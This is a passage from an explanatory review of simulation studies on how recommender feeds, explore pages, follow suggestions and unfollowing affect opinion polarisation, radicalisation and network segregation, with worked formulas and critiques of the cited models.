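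A user who sees 250 posts a day would need more than a year to reach 100,000 encounters, so an unfinished run may give the more useful prediction. The choice of measure also matters. Pansanella and colleagues found that the average distance between people's opinions was not much larger with 80 clusters than with three, because the many small clusters lay close together.

### Small groups and populations that start divided

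In simulations, smaller populations split more easily. Sîrbu and colleagues compared populations of 100 to 1,000 people and found that the change from one cluster to two was more gradual in smaller populations. Some of these split at settings where a large population would agree. They suggest that small populations start with fewer people at each point of the opinion scale, which makes it easier for separate clusters to form. A biased feed may therefore do more to prevent agreement in a small community than on a whole platform.

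Some simulations represented an already divided population by leaving a band of opinions around 0.5 empty at the start. If the band is wider than the confidence bound, no feed can reunite the two sides. With a narrower band, the division and the feed's similarity bias each raise the confidence bound needed for consensus, and together they push it towards 1. Populations that started divided settled sooner than others if they stayed split, and later if they eventually agreed.

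All these results assume that disagreement never pushes people's opinions further apart. Sîrbu and colleagues note that if it did, a feed that mostly brought similar people together could make consensus easier.

### When the feed also carries an extreme outlet

Similarity bias can also protect people from outside influence. Pansanella, Sîrbu and colleagues (2023), in *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments*, added a media outlet whose opinion never changes. After each encounter with another user, a person has a fixed probability of also encountering the outlet.

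With the outlet at 0 and a confidence bound of 0.5, the whole population could move to 0. At smaller bounds, some people stayed out of the outlet's reach. At those bounds, a stronger similarity bias increased fragmentation by producing more clusters. It also reduced radicalisation, leaving fewer people at 0 because a group with opposing opinions survived.

More frequent contact with the outlet did not always win it more followers. The people nearest to it moved to 0 so quickly that they could no longer influence those further away. With less frequent contact, they stayed in between for longer and drew others close enough for the outlet to influence them. A moderate outlet at 0.5 attracted a large central group, but frequent contact with it also left small groups near the ends of the scale.

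### The order of posts in a timeline

A platform can also favour similar opinions by changing the order of posts from a user's contacts. In a model with 100,000 users, each user holds opinion A or opinion B. When users become active, they post their current opinion and then read up to 20 posts from their contacts. They adopt each opinion with a probability equal to its share of those posts. Someone who sees 6 posts for A and 14 for B has a 70% chance of holding B afterwards. The model has no confidence bound, and users have no lasting attachment to their initial opinions.

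The timeline can show posts in random order, oldest first, newest first, or with posts that match the user's opinion first. When the population began evenly split, it stayed evenly split under all four rules. When it began with 20% holding opinion A and 80% holding opinion B, the first three rules also preserved that split. Showing matching posts first reduced A's share to between 6% and 9% after 500 steps, depending on the network.

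Random order and order by age take no account of what a post says, so on average a timeline contains the same mix of opinions as the posts available. Users who copy that mix reproduce it. Putting the user's own opinion first has equal effects on both sides only if both are equally common. Suppose 30 posts are waiting and the timeline has room for 20:

| Posts waiting | What A's supporters see | What B's supporters see | Chance of switching |
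|---|---|---|---|
| 15 for A, 15 for B | 15 for A, 5 for B | 15 for B, 5 for A | 25% for both |
| 6 for A, 24 for B | 6 for A, 14 for B | 20 for B | 70% for A's supporters, 0% for B's |

In the second case, A's supporters run out of posts they agree with and see the majority's opinion, while B's supporters never see A at all. But A never died out in the simulations, even when only 1% of the population held it at the start. Where A's supporters had mostly like-minded contacts, there were enough posts supporting A to fill their timelines.

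In networks where a user's contacts were often linked to one another, neighbourhoods formed in which nearly everyone agreed, although the whole population stayed evenly split between the two opinions. This effect was strongest when the feed showed users their own opinion first. Hardly any such neighbourhoods formed in random networks.

A deliberate nudge has a far larger effect than any of these orderings. The platform replaces a fixed share of the posts with posts for A, whatever the user's contacts wrote. With a share of 10%, or two posts in 20, support for A grew from 20% of the population to a majority within about 100 to 150 steps. By step 500, almost everyone held opinion A.

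With random ordering, B loses a tenth of its expected share each time everyone reads, because 10% of the posts always support A and the rest reflect the population. After five readings each, B's expected share has fallen from 80% to 47%. Nothing raises it again, so it keeps falling until B disappears. Showing the oldest posts first slowed A's takeover most, since users kept seeing opinions that their contacts had since abandoned. When the platform replaced only one post in 20, showing the user's own opinion first also slowed the takeover, because neighbourhoods that agreed on B shielded their members from A.

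One opinion takes over completely only if people copy what they read and have no lasting attachment to their initial opinion. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, where people stay partly attached to their initial opinion, the same nudge would move them only part of the way towards the dominant one.

### Explore pages and popular accounts

Many platforms have an explore page that shows posts from people outside the user's network. De Bruyn and Rocha (2026), in *Popularity-driven interactions in multilayer bounded-confidence opinion dynamics*, simulated 1,000 users who sometimes read a contact and sometimes someone on an explore page. Opinions run from 0 to 1, the step size is 0.5, and only the reader's opinion changes. The main outcome is the number of clusters with at least ten users.

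When the explore page chose people at random, fewer opinion clusters formed at small confidence bounds. Most of this reduction appeared even when users did only a small part of their reading there, and it was largest in networks where people's contacts tended to know one another. Random encounters linked neighbourhoods that would otherwise have settled on separate opinions.

De Bruyn and Rocha then made the explore page favour popular people. Everyone starts with one point and gains another whenever a reader encounters them there, and their chance of appearing is proportional to their points. This feedback alone made little difference to the number of clusters, because attention stayed fairly evenly distributed.

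Viral events made attention much more unequal. At each step, one user, again chosen in proportion to popularity, received a large bonus. If half of the users are active and half of those use the explore page, ordinary encounters add about 250 points per step across the whole population, while one viral event can add 800 points to a single person. After the first step, that person would hold about 39% of all points. De Bruyn and Rocha let popularity build up for 500 steps before opinions began to change.

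When bonuses were 100 or more and half of all reading was on the explore page, two camps could persist at confidence bounds where the population would have reached consensus with a random explore page or none at all. At bounds of 0.4 to 0.5, two camps formed less often and were less equal in size.

A popular user splits the population much as a media outlet does. Suppose the most popular user is at 0.2 and the confidence bound is 0.45. A reader at 0.6 moves to 0.4, while a reader at 0.7 ignores the popular user. As people in the middle keep moving down, those above 0.65 lose the contacts who could have drawn them towards the rest and can form a separate camp. The popular user influences many readers but changes opinion only when reading someone else.

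When users did only a tenth of their reading on the explore page, favouring popular opinions there had a small effect in most networks. In highly clustered networks with confidence bounds up to about 0.3, a popularity-driven page left fewer opinion clusters than no explore page. Replacing random suggestions with popular ones could therefore increase a platform's fragmentation, but still leave it less fragmented than if users saw only their contacts' posts.

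De Bruyn and Rocha count two separate major clusters as polarisation, however far apart the clusters are. Their explore page also selects posts without regard to similarity, so the simulations don't show what happens when a feed favours posts that are both popular and close to the user's own opinion.

### Recommending the average view of a user's network

A recommender can instead use a person's social ties to choose less familiar content. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) simulated users who follow a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule and hear from both their contacts and content creators. The creators change their positions to suit their audiences. Opinions on each topic run from −1 to 1.

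The recommender averages the opinions of the user and everyone who can influence them through at most d links. It offers the five creators closest to that average, and the user chooses one, usually a closer one. At d = 0, it uses only the user's own opinion. For a user at 0.6 whose wider network averages 0.2, it would offer the creators closest to 0.6 at d = 0 and those closest to 0.2 if d were large enough to include that network.

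To measure how clearly opinions form clusters, Schüepp and colleagues use the silhouette coefficient,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a user's average distance from the others in their cluster and b is the average distance from the nearest other cluster. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the coefficient is 0.8. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.4, it is 0.25, and the clusters are hard to tell apart. They measure satisfaction separately, by how close the chosen content is to the user's opinion.

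In simulations with 600 users, 50 creators and two topics, the recommender with d = 0 produced distinct groups around creators. At d = 6 the groups were less distinct, but satisfaction fell substantially. The best compromise was d = 3, where clustering dropped sharply and satisfaction stayed high. Users were more likely to be linked to people with similar opinions, so their immediate contacts added little variety, while people three links away could belong to other groups.

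The method therefore works only if chains of contacts connect different clusters and the platform has data on everyone's opinions. When Schüepp and colleagues raised the average number of contacts from 11 to 21, clustering fell even with d = 0. They also applied the method to a Facebook network of 4,039 users, but had to generate the users' opinions and gave similar ones to people in the same community.

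According to one theorem, social influence and recommendations have opposing effects on users' final opinions. The proof assumes that the weights on the two add up to a fixed total, so increasing one must reduce the other. The simulations are better evidence that the method works, although the silhouette coefficient used to assess them depends only on relative distances. Two tight camps at −0.05 and 0.05 would get the same score as two camps ten times as far apart and ten times as spread out. A lower score therefore means that the clusters are less distinct, but not necessarily that opinions are less polarised.

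### Redirecting ties towards different people

Exposure to different people may have little effect if users can choose new contacts. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, users can also change whom they follow. When their feed shows the opinions closest to their own, the network first separates into like-minded groups, and polarisation is delayed but stronger. In *Positive algorithmic bias cannot stop fragmentation in homophilic networks*, Blex and Yasseri (2020) asked whether a platform could prevent this separation by showing users opinions less like their own.

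Each user in Blex and Yasseri's model belongs to one of two fixed types. At each step, every user forms a new tie and may lose old ones. The more ties a user has to the other type, the more likely the next tie is to someone of their own type. The platform intervenes by redirecting some ties within a type towards the other type. Blex and Yasseri calculate the expected number of ties between the types in an infinitely large network. They conclude that it eventually falls to zero however many ties the platform redirects, and that the intervention barely slows the decline.

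The model's own rule contradicts this conclusion. If s is the share of a user's ties that go to the other type, the chance that the next tie is within the user's own type is f(s), which rises with s and reaches 1 only at s = 1. As ties to the other type become rare, the preference for similar people weakens and users form new ties across the divide. For example, if f(s) = √s and all ties last equally long, the share of ties across the divide settles at about 38%, because 1 − √0.38 is about 0.38. If ties across the divide broke sooner than others, their share would be lower, but users would still keep forming them.

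Blex and Yasseri prove that each additional tie has less effect on the next choice than the one before, so the mix of ties settles down, but not necessarily at zero ties between types. Complete separation would require people to keep choosing only their own type even when nearly all their ties were already within it. If preferences were that strong, redirected ties would have to keep replacing the ones that users dropped. Their model also leaves out social influence, so contact with the other side can't change anyone's type.

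## Simulations of users who like, dislike and watch videos

Rossi and colleagues modelled a single user who sees two kinds of article and can react in only one way. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System and Users' Opinion*, Davidson and Ye extended that model to a whole population and up to 101 stances, with separate rules for liking a video and for watching it. They describe their model as an abstract version of the endless scroll on TikTok's For You page, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels. At each step, every user gets one video, reacts to it and scrolls on. The recommender also promotes videos that are popular with other users, which is the only way users affect one another.

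### Liking and watching

Opinions and stances both run from −1 to 1. The number of stances is k, and they are evenly spaced, so k = 3 means videos at −1, 0 and 1. Whether a user likes, dislikes or ignores a video depends on the gap d between the user's opinion and the video's stance. Each response has a payoff:

- like: ½ + ½ cos(1.5d)
- dislike: ½ − ½ cos(1.5d)
- ignore: ½ − ½ cos(3d)

The probability that a user chooses a response with payoff π is proportional to exp(βπ), so a higher β makes users more likely to choose the response with the highest payoff. The simulations use β = 9, which is high enough that they usually do. Liking is the most likely response up to a gap of 0.70, ignoring between 0.70 and 1.40, and disliking beyond that. The user likes the video 99% of the time at a gap of 0.4, but only 16% of the time at 0.8.

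Watching follows a different rule. A user with opinion x watches a fraction w of a video with stance s, where

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−5xs))

If the opinion or the stance is 0, the user watches half. The user's preference for videos on their own side of neutral grows as either the opinion or the stance becomes more extreme.

The opinion then changes by a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule in which the watched fraction is the video's weight:

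x(t+1) = λ[w s + (1 − w) x(t)] + (1 − λ) x(0)

Suppose a user starts with an opinion of 0.6, has a susceptibility of 0.9 and gets a video with an opinion of 1. The user watches about 95% of it, so the part in square brackets is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98. The new opinion is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.94. The table shows the results of the same formulas for other videos and for a susceptibility of 0.2.

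| Stance of the video | Chance of a like | Share watched | New opinion at λ = 0.9 | New opinion at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | almost 100% | 86% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 85% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| −0.6 | below 1% | 14% | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| −1 | below 1% | 5% | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Likes affect only the feed, while watch time affects both the feed and the user's opinion. This user would therefore move to 0.94 even after disliking the video at 1.

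The model has no repulsion, so opposing videos still pull the user towards them, but only weakly because the user swipes away early. The neutral video moves this user further towards the centre than either opposing video does.

The watch formula also favours movement away from the centre. A user at 0.3 is equally likely to like a video at 0 and a video at 0.6, since both are 0.3 away, but watches 50% of the video at 0 and 71% of the video at 0.6. At a susceptibility of 0.9, the video at 0.6 moves the user outwards by 0.19, while the video at 0 moves the user inwards by 0.14. A feed that offered both equally often would make this user more extreme on average.

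### How the recommender ranks videos

For each user, the recommender gives every stance three scores between 0 and 1:

- The like score A is the share of past showings of that stance that the user liked.
- The watch score is B = ½ + ½ tanh(5(w̄ − 0.25)), where w̄ is the average fraction the user watched.
- The popularity score C is the share of all users' recent likes that went to that stance. "Recent" means the last δ steps, and δ is the recommender's memory.

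The total is

P = (1 − ω)(A + B)/2 + ωC

where ω is the popularity weight. The chance that the user sees a given stance next is proportional to exp(αP). The parameter α sets how strictly the feed exploits past engagement. If one stance leads another by 0.5, it is 2.7 times as likely to appear at α = 2, 33 times at α = 7 and about 8,100 times at α = 18.

Since A counts only likes, the recommender treats a dislike exactly like a video the user ignored. TikTok's feed treats the two differently, at least when users press "Not Interested". In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained automated accounts on cooking videos and then changed how some of them behaved. Cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not Interested", even though the last group watched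 each video before marking it. In repeat runs with cooking, fitness and sports betting, marking worked better than skipping in 10 of 15. If users in the model could reject videos this effectively, they might have more control over where their opinions end up.

The like score also gives old showings as much weight as recent ones, because the memory parameter δ applies only to popularity. If a user liked a stance in 90 of 100 showings and then stopped liking it, the score would halve only after 100 more showings.

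Davidson and Ye took the 25% mark in the watch score from a TikTok audit by Boeker and Urman, which found that watching at least a quarter of a video affected later recommendations. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated that audit in early 2025 with updated methods (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). They found that watching now personalised the feed more strongly than liking or following, and that longer viewing had a larger effect. Davidson and Ye's model instead gives likes and watching equal weight, and its watch score rises little after the halfway point, from 0.92 for a video watched to 50% to almost 1 for one watched to 95%. The new ranking of signals is uncertain, because TikTok's records lacked most of the likes and follows that the new audit's automated accounts had made through the website.

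### A stricter feed

All three experiments use 500 users, 1,000 steps and 50 runs per setting, with a susceptibility of 0.9 in the main results. Each experiment uses two starting populations, both with an average opinion of 0. The neutral population has a single peak around 0 and a standard deviation of 0.378, while the divided population has a peak on each side of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.524. Polarisation is the average distance from the mean opinion, and radicalisation is the mean squared opinion. Each result is the percentage change in one of these measures from the first step to the last.

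The first experiment raised α from 2 to 20, with 21 stances and equal weight on personal engagement and popularity. Stricter feeds (higher α) received more likes and more watch time. They also made the neutral population more polarised and more radical. The largest changes came once α passed 16, where radicalisation rose by 68.89% and polarisation by 34.35%. In the divided population, both measures fell at every value of α.

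The mean squared opinion of the neutral population rose from about 0.14 to 0.24, and the average distance from the mean rose from about 0.31 to 0.42. The divided population started with a mean squared opinion of about 0.27. If both populations had ended at 0.24, radicalisation would have risen by 69% in the neutral population and fallen by 12% in the divided one, so the changes could have opposite signs even if the feed brought both populations to similar final levels. Davidson and Ye conclude that neutral populations are more vulnerable to recommenders, but a population that starts lower also shows a larger increase for the same final level.

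The one exception to the upward trend was at α = 14, where both measures dipped in the neutral population because a single video sometimes went viral. In one such run, users saw a broad mix of videos for about 800 steps, then nearly everyone received the video at 0.1. It collected over 100,000 more likes than any other, out of 500,000 possible, and opinions gathered between 0 and 0.2. In a run at α = 18, no video went viral, and radicalisation rose by 88.34% and polarisation by 39.77%. The wide confidence intervals at α = 14 suggest that a run's outcome depended on chance.

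### The same feed with less susceptible users

Davidson and Ye repeated every experiment with a susceptibility of 0.2. They describe the results as smaller but similar in kind, which is a poor description of the first experiment. At 0.2, polarisation and radicalisation fell in both populations at every value of α. Their main warning, that a strict feed polarises a neutral population, therefore holds at a susceptibility of 0.9, but the effect reverses at 0.2.

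The update rule suggests why. At a susceptibility of 0.9, the latest video can determine most of a user's opinion. For example, it has a weight of 0.86 for the user who moved from 0.6 to 0.94. The spread of opinions then follows that of the videos, whose 21 evenly spaced stances vary far more than the opinions of the neutral population. At 0.2, at least 80% of each new opinion is the user's initial opinion. In the rest, videos from both sides partly cancel out, which draws people slightly towards the middle.

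High susceptibility also makes opinions change implausibly fast. At a susceptibility of 0.9, a user at 0 who sees two videos at 1 in a row moves to 0.45 and then to 0.85. At 0.2, the same user could watch videos at 1 indefinitely and never get past about 0.14. Because the measures use only the opinions at the final step, results at 0.9 also depend partly on which video each user saw last.

In the other two experiments, the lower susceptibility made the changes smaller but left the overall pattern the same. Whether real users' susceptibility is closer to 0.2 or 0.9 therefore matters most when predicting what happens if a feed tries harder to give users what they engaged with before, which is the question people usually ask of such models.

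### How many stances the feed can offer

In the second experiment, Davidson and Ye fixed α at 7 and changed the number of stances. With only two stances, at −1 and 1, likes and watch time both exceeded 90% of their maximum, and both populations became extremely polarised and radical. Rossi and colleagues found this outcome for single users, and the experiment extends it to a whole population.

At a susceptibility of 0.9, even a slight lean can be enough to move a user close to one extreme. A user at 0.2 who sees the video at 1 watches 73% of it and moves to 0.73. The user then likes nearly every video at 1 and abandons those at −1 almost immediately. A user who sees only one side settles near 0.9 plus a tenth of their initial opinion. If every user saw only one side, the mean squared opinion of the neutral population would rise roughly sixfold, from 0.14 to about 0.87.

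A third stance at 0 reverses the result. The neutral video goes viral, and opinions gather around it. A user who sees only neutral videos watches half of each, so their final opinion satisfies

x = λ × ½x + (1 − λ) x(0)

At a susceptibility of 0.9, everyone's final opinion is 18% as strong as their initial one, so polarisation falls by 82%. At 0.2, it is 89% as strong, and polarisation falls by 11%.

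With three to nine stances, both measures fell in both populations, most of all when the number of stances was odd. An odd number puts a video at exactly 0. With an even number, the mildest videos are on either side of 0, so with four stances, for example, the viral video is at −0.33 or 0.33, and the population gathers there. From about 11 stances, most users could find a video close to their own opinion, and virality declined. In one run with 11 stances, the neutral video was still the most popular but received only 21.48% of the likes.

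Davidson and Ye report little change in opinions when there are more stances than that. In their extended results, which go up to 101 stances, a neutral population still becomes somewhat more polarised.

They liken the two-stance case to American party politics and suggest that a system with three or more parties would be much less polarised. The simulations support a narrower claim, that a mild video most users like brings them together, and that the number of stances matters mainly because it determines whether such a video exists and how many alternatives compete with it. To copy the three-stance result, a platform would have to keep the extreme and neutral videos and remove everything in between. Adding moderate videos to a feed that has only extreme ones would be more sensible, although a platform depends on its users to make the moderate ones.

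### How much weight popularity gets

The third experiment used 11 stances, α = 7 and a memory of five steps, and raised the popularity weight ω from 0 to 1. Polarisation and radicalisation rose until ω reached 0.5, especially in the neutral population. Above that, both fell substantially because one mild or neutral video went viral.

A simplified calculation puts the change in about the same place. Suppose that every user is equally happy with seven of the 11 stances and ignores the rest, and let p be the share of recommendations that go to the leading stance. If all seven earn likes at the same rate, p is also the leader's share of likes, and its lead can last only if

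p = 1 / (1 + 6 exp(−αω(7p − 1)/6))

When α = 7 and the popularity weight ω is 0.6, a leading video can keep about 82% of the feed. When ω is 0.5, any lead shrinks until all seven videos have equal shares again. The threshold is near ω = 0.58 for this α. The formula contains only the product of α and ω, so at α = 14 the threshold would be near 0.29. A popularity weight of 0.5 is therefore not a general threshold for real platforms.

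The recommender's memory, meaning the number of past steps from which it counts likes, also affects whether a video goes viral. When the recommender counted only the likes from the previous step, it kept favouring an early leader, and that video went viral. With a longer memory, no video went viral at popularity weights below 0.5, and the weight needed for virality increased with the length of the memory.

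Promoting popular videos can reduce likes or watch time. As ω rose towards 0.5, likes fell slightly because users got more videos that did not suit them. Beyond 0.5, likes recovered as opinions moved towards the viral video, but the average watch rate fell towards 50%. A company that earns money from viewing time might reject that trade-off. However, the loss of watch time may be an artefact of the watch formula, which makes users abandon neutral videos halfway through even when they agree with them completely. Davidson and Ye acknowledge this limitation.

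### Why neutral videos go viral

In the simulations, the viral video was always neutral or close to it, as Davidson and Ye report. Much of this follows from the formulas. Users usually like videos up to 0.70 away, so a video at 0 appeals to everyone between −0.7 and 0.7, about 95% of the neutral starting population, while a video at 1 appeals only to users above 0.3, about 24%. A video in the middle can get likes from people on both sides, so it starts with a large advantage.

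The watch formula barely offsets that advantage in the ranking. Users watch more of extreme videos on their own side, but watching half a video already earns a watch score of 0.92. In the opinion update, a neutral video is the only kind that every user watches half of. Someone at −1 watches less than 1% of a video at 1 but 50% of a video at 0. De Bruyn and Rocha's popular users did not reach everyone and could create a separate camp, whereas a neutral video in this model reaches the most extreme users as easily as the moderates.

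Real users like a much smaller share of videos than the simulated users, who liked more than 80% in the simulations with α = 7 and 21 stances. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) examined 9.2 million views by 347 people. Over their first 120 active days, the share of videos they liked rose from 6% to 12% for accounts they did not follow and from 12% to 18% for accounts they did. Lowering β cannot reduce the simulated share to these levels for a well-matched feed, because even at β = 0 users choose at random between three responses and like a third of what they see.

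Virality depends on a popularity score that counts only likes, so viewers who watch a video without liking it don't add to its score. If most viewers never press the like button and people with strong opinions are more likely to press it, an extreme video could score higher than a neutral one that many more people find acceptable.

In the model, every neutral video pulls users' opinions on an issue, such as vaccines, towards 0. Davidson and Ye defend their result by pointing out that viral content is often inoffensive jokes and memes, but a real user who watches a joke about something else has only spent less time on the issue.

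An audit of TikTok shows how harmless videos can displace divisive ones. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, gave each automated account a history of videos on one divisive topic. The accounts then spent 15 days watching and liking videos that matched their assigned view, along with any cooking videos that appeared. Cooking videos took over the feeds of accounts interested in climate change, vaccines or a flat earth. The eight climate accounts saw only six climate videos in total. The eight accounts interested in US politics saw 5,117 political videos, and cooking videos levelled off at about a quarter of their feed.

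The feed also kept showing the political accounts mostly the side they had started with. Cooking may have succeeded with the other topics because it is popular, but Pecher and colleagues note that vaccine and political hashtags were similarly popular and the feed treated them very differently. Something other than popularity, perhaps a policy on misinformation, probably contributed.

### Virality as a platform policy

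Promoting viral videos reduces polarisation in these simulations because the recommender happens to select neutral ones. Davidson and Ye expect that an extreme viral video would radicalise users, although none of their runs produced one. Their update rule supports that expectation. A user with a susceptibility of 0.9 who starts at −1 and sees only videos at 1 moves slowly at first, then crosses the centre and ends near 0.8 after about 45 videos. With a susceptibility of 0.2, the same user stays almost exactly at −1.

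In the model of Grünter and colleagues, a strong message sent to everyone can push a group back towards neutral, but users in Davidson and Ye's model always move at least slightly towards what they see.

A more immediate problem is that only one video could go viral at a time, except when there were just two stances. The popularity score pools everyone's likes, so the two camps of a divided population share one list of popular videos. Davidson and Ye suggest that different stances could go viral in different groups if the recommender grouped similar users, as is common on real platforms.

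Popularity could drive camps apart if each had its own viral video. For example, one camp might start at −0.3 with a viral video at −0.6, and the other at 0.3 with a viral video at 0.6. With a susceptibility of 0.9, users who see only their camp's video end near −0.57 and 0.57, almost twice as far apart as they began. Raising the popularity weight would then increase polarisation, although it reduced polarisation when everyone shared the same viral video.

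## Simulations of follow suggestions and unfollowing

In most of the simulations above, users change their opinions but not their contacts. Real users also follow and unfollow accounts, often at the platform's suggestion, and each change affects which opinions they see next. Opinions can then move apart, and the network can also separate into groups with few or no links between them, which modellers call segregation. Either can happen without the other.

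### Like-minded contacts who reinforce each other

Averaging alone cannot make a moderate population extreme. Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, replaced it with a rule in which the influences of a user's contacts add up:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + K Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ tanh(α xⱼ)

The left side is the rate at which user i's opinion changes. Aᵢⱼ is 1 while i hears from j and 0 otherwise, K is the strength of social influence, and α is what Baumann and colleagues call the controversialness of the issue. Opinions start between −1 and 1 but can move outside that range. Each contact pushes the user towards the contact's own side of 0, and the push has a maximum because tanh stays between −1 and 1. A contact with an opinion of 0.3 exerts 72% of that maximum at α = 3 and 1.5% at α = 0.05. A user who hears from nobody drifts back to 0.

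Suppose two users at 0.3 and 0.5 hear from each other constantly, with K = 3 and α = 3. The user at 0.3 gets an upward push of 3 × tanh(1.5), or about 2.7, against a pull towards neutral of only 0.3, and both users end near 3. They become extreme without repulsion or contact with anyone extreme. The idea comes from psychological research on group discussion, where moderate people can become more extreme together.

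Each active user contacts ten others, chosen with the same similarity bias γ that Sîrbu and colleagues used. The bias can represent the user's own preference, the platform's algorithm or both. Contacts last for only one step, so the model has no lasting follows. In simulations of 1,000 users with K = 3, Baumann and colleagues found three outcomes:

- At α = 0.05, everyone ended at 0, even with a similarity bias of 2.
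- At α = 3 with no similarity bias, everyone became extreme on the same side.
- At α = 3 with a similarity bias of 3, two extreme camps formed on opposite sides of 0.

Without similarity bias, neutral consensus breaks down once α passes approximately

1 / ((1 + r) K m ⟨a⟩)

where m is the number of people an active user contacts, ⟨a⟩ is the average chance of being active at a given step, and r is the chance that influence also runs back to the user who made contact. The published settings put this threshold at about 0.54 when K = 3. The same approximation gives the final opinions when α = 3 and everyone is on the positive side. The least active users end near 1.4, while someone active at every step ends near 16, because active users get more feedback from people who agree with them.

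In this model, one of the two camps eventually absorbs the other when similarity bias is moderate, but the time this takes grows at least exponentially with the bias.

Baumann and colleagues compared the model with Twitter debates on abortion, gun control and Obamacare, each with between 1,838 and 4,828 users. In both the data and the simulations, the most active users had the most extreme views, and people mostly had contacts on their own side. But the data cover only about a week around a single event in each debate, so one cannot tell from them whether activity made people extreme or extreme people were more active to begin with.

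### Suggesting accounts with shared contacts

Features such as "People you may know" often suggest accounts that share contacts with the user. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, showed that this rule can lead to polarisation even though it does not use opinions and even if users in the model have no wish to avoid disagreement. New links go mostly to friends of friends, so the network forms tight-knit communities, each of which can sustain its own opinion.

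The simulations also included mixed populations, in which some users move towards the other side after contact with it and others move away. Linking users who share few contacts made opinions in these populations more moderate.

*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) compares friend-of-a-friend links with links to anyone who shares the user's opinion, in a model where opinions spread by copying. Friend-of-a-friend links increased final polarisation and broke the network into many small pieces instead of the usual two.

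Real platforms use both shared contacts and shared interests. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, combined them in one formula. The chance that user i gets a link to user j is

ρ Hᵢⱼ + (1 − ρ) Sᵢⱼ

H favours users with similar opinions, and γ is again the similarity bias. S favours users with shared contacts and is roughly proportional to n^κ, where n is the number of contacts the two users share. (The paper writes β for γ and η for κ.) Someone with six shared contacts is six times as likely to be suggested as someone with one when κ = 1, and 216 times as likely when κ = 3. The weight ρ sets the balance between the two rules. Users accept every suggestion and drop one existing contact at random. They then update their opinions using a version of Baumann and colleagues' rule that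 averages the contacts' influences instead of adding them.

Polarisation here is the standard deviation of opinions, and radicalisation is their mean absolute value.

| Suggestion rule | Polarisation stays low | Polarisation rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly similar opinions (ρ above 0.5, γ = κ) | Strength below about 1 | Strength above about 1: two camps of similar size with no links between them |
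| Mostly shared contacts (ρ below 0.5, γ = κ) | Strength up to 1 and somewhat beyond | Higher strengths: one large community and many small opposing ones |
| Strong preference for similar opinions, weak preference for shared contacts (κ below 1) | ρ below 0.5 | ρ above 0.5: two linked camps, which move further apart above about 0.75 |

Low polarisation is not a good outcome in this model, because a population that stays connected ends up agreeing on an extreme opinion. With the chosen settings, opinions can range from −10 to 10, and such a population ends with everyone near 9.95 or everyone near −9.95. Radicalisation was lowest when ρ was between 0.5 and 0.75, where two camps with milder opinions remained linked.

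Dantas Franco and colleagues conclude that a weak preference for shared contacts can offset the divisive effect of matching people by opinion. The benefit was greatest when κ was below 0.4. At κ = 0.3, someone with six shared contacts is only 1.7 times as likely to be suggested as someone with one, so some of the benefit may come from suggestions that are close to random.

### What unfollowing adds

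*Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (Sasahara, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combines bounded confidence with one-way follows. Opinions run from −1 to 1. At each step, one user looks at the ten latest posts from the accounts they follow, and their opinion moves towards the average of those within the confidence bound. The user then reposts one of these posts or writes a new one. With probability q, the user also unfollows an account that shared a post outside the bound and follows another.

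Unfollowing an account whose posts fall outside a user's confidence bound removes the chance of later influence, although those posts have no influence at the time. Suppose a user at 0 has a bound of 0.4 and follows an account at 0.6. If that account later drifts to 0.35, it can draw the user towards it only if the user still follows it.

In simulations with 100 users and a confidence bound of 0.4, influence without unfollowing could split opinions after a long time but left the network intact. Unfollowing without influence slowly sorted users into like-minded groups. Influence and unfollowing together produced separate groups with uniform opinions much faster. The small bound also contributes to the split, since 0.4 on the scale used here equals 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, where the original bounded-confidence models also tend to produce more than one cluster. With a large enough bound, users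 agreed despite unfollowing.

The rule for choosing a replacement account had little effect on the final number of opinion groups. Sasahara and colleagues tried random accounts, the original posters of reposted messages, and accounts that had recently posted something the user agreed with. The last rule, which represents a platform's follow suggestions, more than doubled the speed of separation. Choosing original posters doubled the number of closed triads, in which a user follows two accounts and one of those follows the other. Users in closed triads can get the same opinion from several sources.

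These results suggest that a platform has more to gain from changing how people unfollow than from changing whom it suggests they follow. Sasahara and colleagues propose a "snooze" button as an alternative to unfollowing, a warning when users are about to drop their only source of particular information, and fewer suggestions that close triads. They did not simulate any of these measures, and a snooze that users kept renewing would have the same effect as unfollowing.

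Their simulated network was as segregated as a Twitter network from the 2010 US midterm elections, but this is weak evidence for the model because the researchers stopped the simulation when the two matched. If the simulation continues, the groups eventually lose all contact, which had not happened on Twitter. At the stopping point, the simulated network also had a similar share of closed triads and a similar two-peaked distribution of distances between users, which is better evidence. Baumann and colleagues' model also resembles Twitter data but includes a kind of reinforcement that this model lacks, so a snapshot of a divided network cannot establish which process divided it.

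### Suggesting posts and suggesting accounts

*Segregation Before Polarization* extends this model with a recommender. Its 500 users each follow about 15 accounts and also get up to ten recommended posts per step. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and the confidence bound is 0.45. All users act at once, in three stages:

1. They move towards the average of all posts within the bound, with step size μ.
2. With probability q, they unfollow one account whose post was outside the bound and follow the author of a recommended post within it.
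3. With probability p, they repost something within the bound. Otherwise, they post their own current opinion.

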